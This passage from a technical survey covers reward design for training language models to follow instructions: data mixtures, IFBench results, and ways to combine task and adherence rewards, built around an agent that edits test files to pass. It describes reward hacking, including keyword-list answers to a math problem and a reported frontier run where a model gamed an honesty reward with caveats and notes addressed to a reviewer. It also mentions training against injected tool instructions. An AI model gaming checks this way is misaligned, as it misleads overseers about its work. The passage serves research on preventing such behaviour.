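| Math | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) | Based on the tests the program passes |
| Chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) | A judge model's score from 0 to 1 |

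The constraint prompts come from IF-RLVR and have up to five constraints each, but the reward is all-or-nothing instead of a sum over the constraints. For the smaller Think model, the researchers dropped any prompt that the starting model solved in more than five of eight attempts. As in Tülu 3, the type of prompt determines the scorer, so the model isn't rewarded for format on math problems or for content on constrained requests.

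Testing every possible mixture would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, tracked the benchmark scores, and gave somewhat more weight to the math and constraint data, which seemed most effective.

Their most informative experiment compared training on constraints alone with training on the mixture. Training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers. The mixed run reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the judge model's reward on the chat prompts, which keeps the model writing proper answers. A mixed run is therefore useful even though no single prompt has two rewards, because a habit of writing bad answers to satisfy a word count check would lose reward on the chat prompts.

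The mixed run also earned a lower training reward on each kind of prompt than a run on that kind alone, but it did no worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that mixing reduces over-optimization, in which a model gets better at earning the reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. The mixed run had also seen fewer prompts of each kind after the same number of steps, which probably contributed to its lower reward.

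Olmo 3 learned to follow constraints mostly during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 77.9% on IFEval after fine-tuning, 75.9% after DPO and 88.2% after reinforcement learning. Its IFBench scores at the same stages were 30.0%, 28.3% and 41.6%. The Instruct model of the same size gained only 3.0 points on IFBench from reinforcement learning. This again fits the idea that reasoning helps with unfamiliar constraints, although the two models also differed in their data and in how much they could write.

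Longer training helped even more. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 47.6% on IFBench in its first release, and Olmo 3.1, a version with extended reinforcement learning, scored 68.1%. That gain was larger than the gain from the entire first reinforcement learning stage, so the early scores for this kind of training may have been limited more by when the developers stopped than by the reward itself.

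Other developers have also moved toward mixing tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but trained the Nemotron 3 family on all tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run with 21 training environments, including instruction-following, and reports that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also describes a single unified run, with environments that include office work, search and terminal use. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), format and rule constraints make up 19% of one reinforcement learning mixture and 21% of another, close to the share for code. Mellum2's developers also limited multiple-choice questions, because too many seemed to make the model worse at following instructions.

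*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, still has a separate stage for instruction-following. That stage uses the IF-RLVR prompts, 60,000 new prompts, and an older synthetic set that has up to ten constraints per prompt and that the developers found noisy.

The clearest evidence in favor of a separate stage comes from *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open recipe. Its instruction-following stage comes after math and code, and uses 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints. A large language model expanded a hand-written set of constraints into varied combinations and wrote a Python program to check each constraint. The developers removed any prompt on which that same model failed four times in a row, since the program might be wrong or the constraints impossible. Another 13,000 prompts are conversations, and a judge model checks some of their requirements. A response earns the reward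 only if it meets every requirement.

After 90 steps, the model's IFEval score had risen from 90.5% to 94.5% and its IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 67.9% to 71.1%, while its score on the 30 problems of a 2025 math competition fell from 87.6% to 86.4%, well within the noise. The model did not show the severe regressions that NVIDIA saw, perhaps because the stage was short. The improvement lasted through later training on tool use, coding, search and human preferences, and the finished model scored 95.4% on IFEval and 76.9% on IFBench.

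A third approach is to train a specialist and then have the final model imitate it. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers train one copy of the model for 1,400 steps on Olmo 3's constraint prompts to make it an instruction-following expert. They reward the fraction of constraints met, a rule they also attribute to Olmo 3, although the Olmo 3 report describes an all-or-nothing reward. The final model then learns to match the expert's token probabilities, without a verifier. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines approaches. The Super model goes through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learns the skills of specialized teachers by imitation.

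These recipes use different models, data and amounts of training, so their results don't show whether mixing works better than a separate stage, or whether partial credit works better than all-or-nothing rewards. They do show that a model can get much better at checkable constraints with little or no loss in math ability when the two appear in separate prompts.

### Current scores

IFBench scores have risen quickly. The table gives results that *Rufus-Air* reports for open models with 100 to 122 billion parameters. An answer counts only if it meets every constraint in its prompt. Amazon's researchers ran the test for Rufus-Air, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, and took the other scores from public sources.

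| Model | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 69.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 68.6 |
| Solar-Open | 57.7 |
| Mistral | 48.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 33.6 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 29.3 |

Rufus-Air, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 all started from the same base model, so post-training alone accounts for a gap of more than 40 points. Adherence rewards explain only part of that gap. Rufus-Air scored 57.8% after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and its later instruction-following stage added 14 points.

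Mehta and Chen (2026) report the newest result in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They further trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on requests with many requirements written by experts. Its IFBench score rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, a gain of 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 6.7). This score is the share of individual constraints met, a more lenient measure than the one used in the table.

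Their reward is a compromise between the two rules. It takes the share of requirements met, adds a bonus of 0.5 if all of them are met, and divides by 1.5. With three requirements, the first two add about 0.22 each and the last adds about 0.56, so the reward gives some credit for partial success but strongly favors meeting every requirement. A judge model scored the responses in training, while programs score IFBench, so the gain shows that training on judged requirements can improve performance on those a program can check.

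Rising scores make IFBench less useful as a test of unfamiliar constraints. Olmo 3, Nemotron-Cascade and Instella-MoE all trained on the IF-RLVR prompts, which come from the same researchers as the benchmark and include a few near-copies of its constraints.

A high IFBench score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves under outcome pressure, because a model could reach 100% without ever following an instruction that made its task harder. IFBench checks only the constraints, not the quality of the answer, and Pyatkin and colleagues reviewed its prompts by hand to avoid cases in which a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both.

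## Ways to combine an adherence reward with a task reward

In most of the recipes above, a prompt came with either a constraint to check or a problem to solve. The online-shop request has both, since the agent should fix the code and leave the test files alone. A rollout can earn the task reward but not the adherence reward, so developers need a rule for combining the two scores into one. Some large training runs already score a response in more than one way. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model. Each response to an instruction-following prompt was scored twice, once by instruction checks and once by a judge model with a list of criteria.

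### Sums, penalties and gates

Let T be the task reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let V be 1 if the checker detects a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest rules are:

weighted sum: reward = T + w × (1 − V)

penalty: reward = T − λ × V

gate: reward = T × (1 − V)

The weighted sum adds a fixed bonus w for compliance, while the penalty subtracts λ for a violation. If w and λ are equal, the two rewards differ by the same constant in every rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant, so the bonus and the penalty give identical advantages and have the same effect on training. This equivalence fails if the bonus isn't fixed. For example, an agent rewarded for each compliant tool call can raise its score by making more calls.

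V can also be a count. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) defines an agent's reward as task success minus λ times the number of its tool calls that violate a written policy.

The gate reduces a successful rollout's task reward to 0 if a violation is detected. A failed rollout gets 0 whether or not it broke the rule. Gates can also apply to part of a score. In the LongCat-Flash recipe, the judge model's score drops to 0 if the response fails any criterion the developers marked as essential.

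The table applies these rules to the four rollouts from the online-shop example, with a verifier that detects every edit to a test file. A is the honest fix, B and C are honest failures, and D edits the test.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Penalty of 1, or the gate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
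| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A penalty of 0.5 is too small, because the update still reinforces D. A penalty of 1 gives D the same reward as the honest failures, as the gate does, and a penalty of 2 gives it a lower reward than theirs.

Equal weights can produce ties that few users would accept. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train agents on tasks in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. An agent gets one point for completing the user's task and one for not carrying out the attack. An agent that does nothing therefore earns one point, the same as an agent that completes the task but also carries out the attack.

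### When violating pays

Training makes violations more common if rollouts that break the rule earn a higher average reward than rollouts that keep it. As before, p_c and p_v are the chances of success when complying and when violating. The chance that the checker detects a violation is q. We assume for now that the checker never flags a compliant rollout and that it catches successful and failed violations equally often.

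A complying rollout receives an average reward of p_c under either rule. Under a penalty, a violating rollout receives an average task reward of p_v and loses λ if the violation is detected, which happens with probability q. Under the gate, it receives a reward of 1 only if it succeeds at the task and the violation goes undetected.

| Rule | Average when complying | Average when violating | Violating pays when |
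|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | p_c | p_v − λq | p_v − p_c > λq |
| Gate | p_c | p_v × (1 − q) | p_v × (1 − q) > p_c |

The left side of the penalty's condition is the outcome pressure defined earlier, so the penalty must exceed that pressure divided by the detection rate.

Suppose p_c is 0.3, p_v is 0.8 and q is 0.9. The outcome pressure is then 0.5, and the penalty must exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, for compliance to earn more reward. With the gate, complying rollouts average 0.3 and violating ones 0.08, so compliance earns more without any tuning.

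Now suppose the task is impossible without breaking the rule, so p_c is 0. Under the gate, complying rollouts always score 0, while violating rollouts average 0.08 because one in ten escapes detection and most of those succeed. The gate therefore favors violation. A penalty can still favor compliance, but it must exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. With perfect detection, the gate would give every rollout on this task a score of 0, so the model would learn nothing from it, not even to stop and report the problem.

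A gate, which gives the task reward only when a checker finds no violation, can fail even when the model could complete the task while following the instruction. Let p_c and p_v be the model's success rates when it complies and when it violates the instruction, and let q be the fraction of violations the checker catches. The gate favors compliance only if q > 1 − p_c/p_v. If p_v is 0.8, the checker must catch about 63% of violations when p_c is 0.3, and almost 99% when p_c is 0.01. A gate is therefore least reliable on tasks that are hardest to complete while complying, where the model has the most to gain from a violation.

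A penalty has the opposite difficulty, since developers must choose its size without knowing the outcome pressure on each task. But if T is 0 or 1, the outcome pressure can't exceed 1, so any penalty above 1 ÷ q is large enough for every task. With 90% detection (q = 0.9), that threshold is about 1.11.

Large penalties can teach agents to do nothing, because agents also break rules by accident. Suppose 20% of honest attempts do so, the honest success rate is still 0.3, the detection rate is 0.9 and the penalty is 2. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.06, while doing nothing scores 0, so training would favor doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026) observed the extreme case in *RLVP*, where agents trained on a penalty with no task reward stopped completing tasks. The gate doesn't favor inaction in this way, because no rollout can score below 0.

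False alarms weaken both the penalty and the gate. If the checker also flags 10% of compliant rollouts, the penalty in the main example must exceed 0.5 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63, and the average reward for compliant rollouts under the gate falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

The detection rate, q, can also change during training. If the verifier compares only the test files, an agent that edits a data file loaded by the tests keeps its full reward. Such rollouts become more common, so q falls even though the verifier hasn't changed. In the main example, the gate stops favoring compliance once q falls below 0.63, and a penalty of 0.6 stops favoring it below 0.83. Developers who measured q only before training would not notice the drop. The gate is affected only by the detection rate among successful rollouts, which is likely to be lower than the rate among failed ones if the violations that work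 best are also the hardest to detect.

### Where an added score can change the model

These averages give the direction of training but not whether a particular group of rollouts contributes anything. Li and Shi answer that question with the formula for the variance of a sum. Let S be any score that developers add to the task reward with weight β. Within a group of rollouts:

variance(T + βS) = variance(T) + β² × variance(S) + 2β × covariance(T, S)

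When the total variance is zero, the group adds nothing to the update, as described earlier. Li and Shi go further and equate the advantage with the variance. This is imprecise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a group with a larger variance doesn't produce larger advantages. The formula does show where the differences between rollouts come from.

For a penalty, S is −V and β is λ. In the online-shop group with a penalty of 1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.1875 and −0.25, which add up to 0.1875. The last term is negative because the rollout that broke the rule also succeeded, so the penalty cancels part of the reinforcement from the task reward.

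When all rollouts fail or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, so any signal must come from the added score. Li and Shi give the example of a group of four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test. A penalty for editing test files still produces an update if only some of the attempts edited them.

| Group of rollouts | Task reward alone | With a penalty | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
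| All fail, some violate | No signal | Signal against violations | No signal |
| All succeed, some violate | No signal | Signal against violations | Signal against violations |
| All comply, some succeed | Signal for success | Signal for success | Signal for success |
| All comply, all fail | No signal | No signal | No signal |

The penalty improves on the gate in groups where every rollout fails the task, which are common when training starts on hard tasks. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in those groups, so a developer who picks a tiny one to be cautious still gets the full effect. If three rollouts score 0 and one scores −λ, the normalized advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, whatever λ is.

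The same statistics can be used to measure outcome pressure. Dividing the covariance of T and V by the variance of V gives the success rate of violating rollouts minus that of complying ones. In the online-shop group, this is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or 0.67, as calculated earlier. Developers who log both scores can check during training whether their penalty is still large enough, at least for violations that the checker detects.

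This account fits Yu's analysis, which sets two conditions for a checker's verdicts to be informative. First, task success must not already imply compliance. If it does, a gate selects the same rollouts as the task reward alone. Second, the actions that the policy restricts must appear in both permitted and forbidden situations. A banking agent that sees only forbidden transfers in training can avoid every penalty by never transferring money.

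### Normalizing the rewards separately

The methods so far combine the two scores into one total before GRPO normalizes it. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the advantages then depend only on the total, so rollouts with equal totals are treated the same, however they earned them. For example, under an equally weighted sum, a rollout that completes the task by violating the instruction and one that follows the instruction but fails the task both total 1.

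Adding the rewards before normalizing them also gives more influence to whichever reward varies more. Bai and colleagues show this by rewriting each reward as its average plus its standard deviation times a normalized score. The averages cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average, so each normalized score is weighted by its reward's standard deviation. If the task reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the adherence reward has one of 0.4, the task reward gets five times the weight, even though both have the same coefficient in the formula. In a numerical example by Hu and colleagues with three rewards, one reward supplies 91.1% of the variance used to compute the normalization denominator.

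Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

combined score = w₁ × (T − average T) ÷ SD(T) + w₂ × (C − average C) ÷ SD(C)

Here C is the adherence reward and SD is the standard deviation within the group. A final step rescales the combined scores across the batch of prompts so adding more rewards doesn't produce larger updates.

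With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, the totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step. A rollout that earns both rewards therefore gets a larger advantage than one that earns only one.

Normalizing each reward separately can still hide differences between rollouts. If a group of three rollouts has rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, and with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues state that their method gives nonzero advantages for this group, but that is true only if the weights are unequal. A constraint that makes the task harder can easily produce such a group, when some rollouts succeed by breaking it and the rest follow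 it and fail.

Separate normalization also changes how large the penalty must be. With perfect detection, the weight on adherence, relative to a task weight of 1, must exceed the correlation between success and violation within the group, which is 0.58 in the online-shop group. Because a correlation can't be greater than 1, a weight just above 1 always favors compliance on average, however the developers scaled the original rewards. Undetected violations still go unpenalized.

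Liu and colleagues first tested the method on tool calling. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. The other, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with separate normalization. Correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a model twice the size, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6. When they instead left out the division by the standard deviation, as some newer algorithms do, the smaller model never learned the format.

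A second experiment is closer to a case where following the constraint makes the task harder. The researchers trained three models on competition math, with one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, followed by the share of answers over the limit, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Separate normalization |
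|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

Both methods got the models to stay within the limit almost all the time, and the models lost less accuracy with separate normalization. All three still ended below their starting accuracy, so the limit reduced accuracy even with the better formula.

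Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Violations clearly increased only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The thresholds above suggest another explanation: shortening answers reduced accuracy so little that even half the original weight was enough to favor short ones.

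Giving the length reward only to correct answers, instead of giving the correctness reward only to answers within the length limit, prioritizes correctness but weakens the length constraint. With separate normalization, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The same change would be much riskier for the ban on editing tests. If only successful rollouts can receive the adherence bonus w, complying rollouts average p_c × (1 + w) and violating ones average p_v × (1 + w × (1 − q)). With the earlier values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the bonus has to exceed about 2.27 before complying yields the higher average reward, which is about four times the bonus needed when failed rollouts can receive it too. If p_c is 0, no bonus is large enough. Making the bonus conditional on success is reasonable for a preference such as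 brevity, but a poor choice for a rule that the user expects the agent to follow even when it fails the task.

Other groups have found smaller benefits from separate normalization. Hu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on code generation with seven rewards. Separate normalization raised the average share of problems solved by 1.6 points for the largest model, but the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points for the three smaller ones. In *CONCUR* (2026), Leng, Si and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of math, code, instruction-following and writing. On the instruction-following benchmarks, separate normalization scored 0.2 and 0.5 points higher than GRPO for the two Qwen3 models and 3.0 points lower for Olmo 3. The gains in the original experiments probably depend on the rewards having very different scales or difficulty. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) raises a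 more basic objection, that separate normalization still weights the rewards implicitly and leaves their conflicting updates in place.

Separate normalization can also magnify trivial differences. Leng and colleagues describe a group of eight correct answers in which one has a length score just 0.01 below the rest. After normalization, that answer receives a larger penalty than a wrong answer does in a group where half the answers are wrong. Their method, CONCUR, adjusts the normalized scores so that a secondary reward can never reverse the order set by the main one. By default, it also gives equal secondary scores to all answers that earn the full main reward. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.8% on math with CONCUR, compared with 41.3% with separate normalization alone.

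This is sensible for a length reward. But if task success is the main reward and a rule against editing tests is the secondary one, it would remove the difference in reward between an honest fix and an edited test, because both earn the full task reward and only the adherence score separates them. Developers who want to protect a constraint that makes the task harder would have to make adherence the main reward.

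Hu and colleagues instead leave the total reward unchanged and replace its standard deviation in the denominator with a term based on the correlations between the rewards. Within a group, this only makes the whole update larger or smaller, so it can't change whether a violating rollout scores above a complying one. It can still affect training by giving some groups more influence than others. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on the two-point security reward scored 47.9% with this method and 31.4% with GRPO on a separate benchmark's combined measure of usefulness and resistance to attack. Much of the difference came from usefulness. Without attacks, the agent completed 64.8% of its tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after the modified version.

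A shared denominator causes another complication when success and compliance conflict. Their covariance is then negative, which shrinks the variance of the total reward and, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns, can turn noise into large advantages. Sometimes the amplified rollout is the one that should be reinforced. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight rollouts comply with the instructions but fail the task, seven violate the instructions but succeed, and one complies and succeeds. With equal weights, the first fifteen each have a total reward of 1 and the last has 2, which gives it an advantage of +3.87. If the last rollout had violated the instructions and failed instead, its advantage would be −3.87.

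### Setting a limit on violations

Instead of choosing a penalty, developers can choose how many violations they will tolerate and let the training code find the penalty. They maximize the average task reward on the condition that the average of V stays at or below a limit d. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the standard form, which folds the condition into a single objective:

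average T − λ × (average V − d)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that changes during training. The training code alternates between two steps. It improves the model for the current λ, then updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average V − d), or 0 if that is negative

If the limit is 2%, the step size is 0.5 and the model violates the rule in 22% of rollouts, each update adds 0.1 to λ. If the violation rate stays the same, λ reaches 0.6 after six updates, above the 0.56 needed in the example with 90% detection. Violations then become less common, and once their rate falls below 2%, λ starts to fall too. Under certain conditions, including roughly that the limits can be met with some margin, this procedure has the same optimum as the original problem, but training a large neural network isn't guaranteed to find it.

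Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this method with GRPO and found that the order of normalizing matters here too. If the rewards are added before normalizing, changing the multiplier for one constraint also changes the shared denominator, and with it the influence of every other reward. In a small grid world with a limit of 1% on two kinds of violation, this made the effective weights fluctuate and become much larger than the set multipliers. Violations fell almost to zero, well below the limit. When the rewards were normalized separately, the multipliers had their intended effect.

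They also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes for a car, which let them compare a gate directly with a limit. The benchmark score is itself a gate, since a collision or leaving the drivable area sets a scene's score to zero.

| Training method | Score in real scenes | Score in synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Gated benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
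| Limits on violations, rewards added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits on violations, rewards normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training directly on the gated score made the model worse at that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost training signal, because a route with any serious violation gets zero however good the rest of it is. The limits worked better but were not met. In real scenes, the best version kept 92.8% of routes in the drivable area, up from 78.9% before this training but below the 99% target.

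Task success can also be the constraint. On grade-school math, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers while setting minimum rates for correctness and format. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% using Liu and colleagues' method, which gives each reward a fixed weight. Its answers were also about twice as long as those from Liu and colleagues' method, so part of the gap reflects a different tradeoff between brevity and accuracy.

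An average limit has a serious weakness for user instructions because one value of λ applies to every prompt, so violations will persist on the tasks where they most raise the chance of success. A model can meet a 2% limit by breaking the rule only on the hardest 2% of tasks, which are the ones where a user most needs the instruction to hold. Separate limits for easy and hard tasks would help if developers can tell them apart. The limit also applies only to detected violations, so if the model moves to ones that the checker misses, the measured rate falls and the training code lowers the penalty.

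### Putting the instruction first

Any finite penalty sets an exchange rate between task success and violations. Lexicographic methods avoid this by comparing options on the most important goal first and using the next goal only to break ties. *EvoIdeator* (2026) traces the idea in reinforcement learning to work from 1998. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that some instructions should have this strict priority. It proposes that an instruction to shut down take priority over helping with the task, and that moral principles in a system prompt take priority over what the user asks.

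When outcomes are uncertain, strict priority for adherence can make an agent give up on a task to avoid a very small risk of a violation. Suppose a coding agent can edit the test, with 0.9 expected violations and a 0.8 chance of success; debug, with 0.02 expected violations and a 0.3 chance of success; or stop, with no violations and no chance of success. A strict rule always chooses stopping because it has the fewest expected violations.

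A thresholded version keeps every option whose expected violations are within a small margin δ of the lowest, then picks the one with the best chance of success. With δ at 0.05, the agent debugs. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops a method of this kind for agents that must obey norms. The margin brings back some of the trade-off that strict priority was meant to remove, since an agent may accept up to 0.05 extra expected violations for any gain in success. The method does not determine the right value of δ.

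*LPPG-RL* (2025) turns the same idea into a training method in which higher-priority goals act as constraints on lower-priority ones. Language-model training can apply it more simply, by ranking the rollouts in a group. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, then ranks shorter correct answers above longer ones. To protect an instruction, developers would rank rollouts by compliance first and success second, which puts the honest fix first, the honest failures next and the edited test last. If both scores are yes or no, a penalty above 1 already produces this order.

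A rule meant to put primary criteria first can end up giving a higher reward to outputs that fail them. EvoIdeator, which trains models to propose scientific ideas, has five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. By this formula, an idea that meets all nine criteria scores 5, while one that fails two primary criteria and meets the rest scores 7.

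## Meeting the constraint while failing its purpose

The rules for combining rewards are based on the assumption that a high adherence score means the model did what the user wanted. This assumption fails under reward hacking, when the model earns the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task or the constraint. This happened in some cases during IF-RLVR, the constraint training described earlier.

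### A flower shop and five keywords

Pyatkin and colleagues print one trained model's answer to a math question. A shop sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more a day for each yuan it cut from the price. The model has to find the price cut that maximizes daily profit (19.6 yuan) and the resulting profit (10,404 yuan). The prompt also requires the response to use the word "interview" at least five times, run to at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections, and include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

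The model repeated a list of six bold words and never mentioned the price. One round of the list satisfies the keyword check, and three rounds satisfy the check for "interview". A program that counts marked phrases accepts the six bold words as six highlighted sections. The length check passes after 162 rounds, or 972 words. If each constraint is worth one point, a correct solution of 960 words would fail the length check and earn less than the list, because no part of the reward depended on the math.

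The trained model could still solve grade-school math problems when the prompt had no constraints, with its GSM8K score falling only from 84.3% to 83.2%. But its score for chat answers on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The earlier DPO stage had raised that score from 12.4, so constraint training undid more than half of the improvement. A GSM8K score depends only on the final number, while an AlpacaEval score depends on the whole answer, so a model that writes thinner answers would lose much more on AlpacaEval.

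Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10. They removed the constraints from the prompts shown to the judge, so it rated only how well each answer served the underlying request. On both benchmarks, answers from the model before constraint training scored higher. Some drop is unavoidable, since a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will look bad to a judge that isn't shown that constraint.

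*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It reports the same kind of training on five small-model configurations, where average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9% while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had passed the check before training, so the model was clearly capable of a better answer that met the constraint. One such prompt asks for an explanation of a Python function without using any word more than five times. The model passed with a three-sentence explanation before training and with the one-word answer "config" afterward.

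Larger models do this too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request, but when the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it returned little more than the digits 0 to 4 and scored 2.00. In all three comparisons, the Olmo 3 models gave lower-quality answers on IFBench after reinforcement learning than before. Their mixed training protected their AlpacaEval scores, but apparently not the quality of their answers to prompts with constraints.

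### An honesty reward and a pile of caveats

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a similar failure in a February 2026 reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept gaming it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't.

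Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments, and resumed. Restarting has an advantage over correcting the reward and continuing, because if every rollout already contains too many caveats, the corrected scores may be equally low for all of them and the model would learn nothing from them.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it computed the honesty reward or how often the model gamed it, so the account is better evidence that this happens in frontier training than of how common it is. The wider problem continued after the rollback. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

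### Loose checkers, conflicts and learned tests

An answer can pass its check and still be useless for at least three reasons, which call for different repairs.

The checker may accept answers that break the instruction. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that looks only for paired brackets will accept the literal text "<<title>>".

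A constraint may conflict with the task, so that no answer can satisfy both well. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Their training data probably contains many such prompts, because they screened only the benchmark for these conflicts.

The model may also learn to pass the checker's test without serving the user's purpose. In this case, the checker applies the constraint correctly and a good compliant answer exists, but the model finds an easier way to pass.

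The flower-shop answer is mainly a case of a model learning to pass the test. Nearly all the checkers were correct, since the answer does contain the required words. The highlighting check is loose because it counts a single bold word as a section, but tightening it would only make the model put longer phrases in bold. The constraints don't really conflict with the task either. A model could give a silly but correct answer by presenting the solution as an interview with the shop's owner and working through the algebra at length.

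The honesty case is harder to classify. A conflict seems unlikely, because a model can state the doubts that matter and leave out the rest, though Anthropic doesn't report whether candor reduced the model's task reward. The other two explanations overlap here. A program can count words correctly and still accept a useless answer, but a checker that rewards needless caveats measures honesty incorrectly, because exaggerated doubt also misleads the reader. So the checker was probably too loose, and the model learned to do what it rewarded. The notes to an absent reviewer also suggest that the model learned to satisfy a test, since they were useful only to a grader.

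### Adding a preference model

To repair IF-RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second score, from a preference model like those in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let C be the constraint score and S the preference model's score:

final reward = C + 1, if C > 0 and S > 7

final reward = C − 0.5, if C > 0 and S ≤ 7

final reward = C, if C ≤ 0

The threshold is 7 because that was about the average score the preference model gave over a large set of answers. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however good it is.

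Suppose again that each constraint is worth one point and that the preference model scores the keyword list below 7. The list then earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A good solution that misses only the length requirement earns 3 + 1 = 4, so training now favors it over the list. A good solution that misses two constraints earns 3, which is still less than the list. The difference between a good and a bad answer is worth one and a half constraints. This helps against keyword lists, but it also lets the model give up a constraint in exchange for a better answer.

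| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The repair recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench and 5.0 of the 11.1 gained on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues call the repaired model "slightly lower" on instruction-following, which understates the loss on IFBench.

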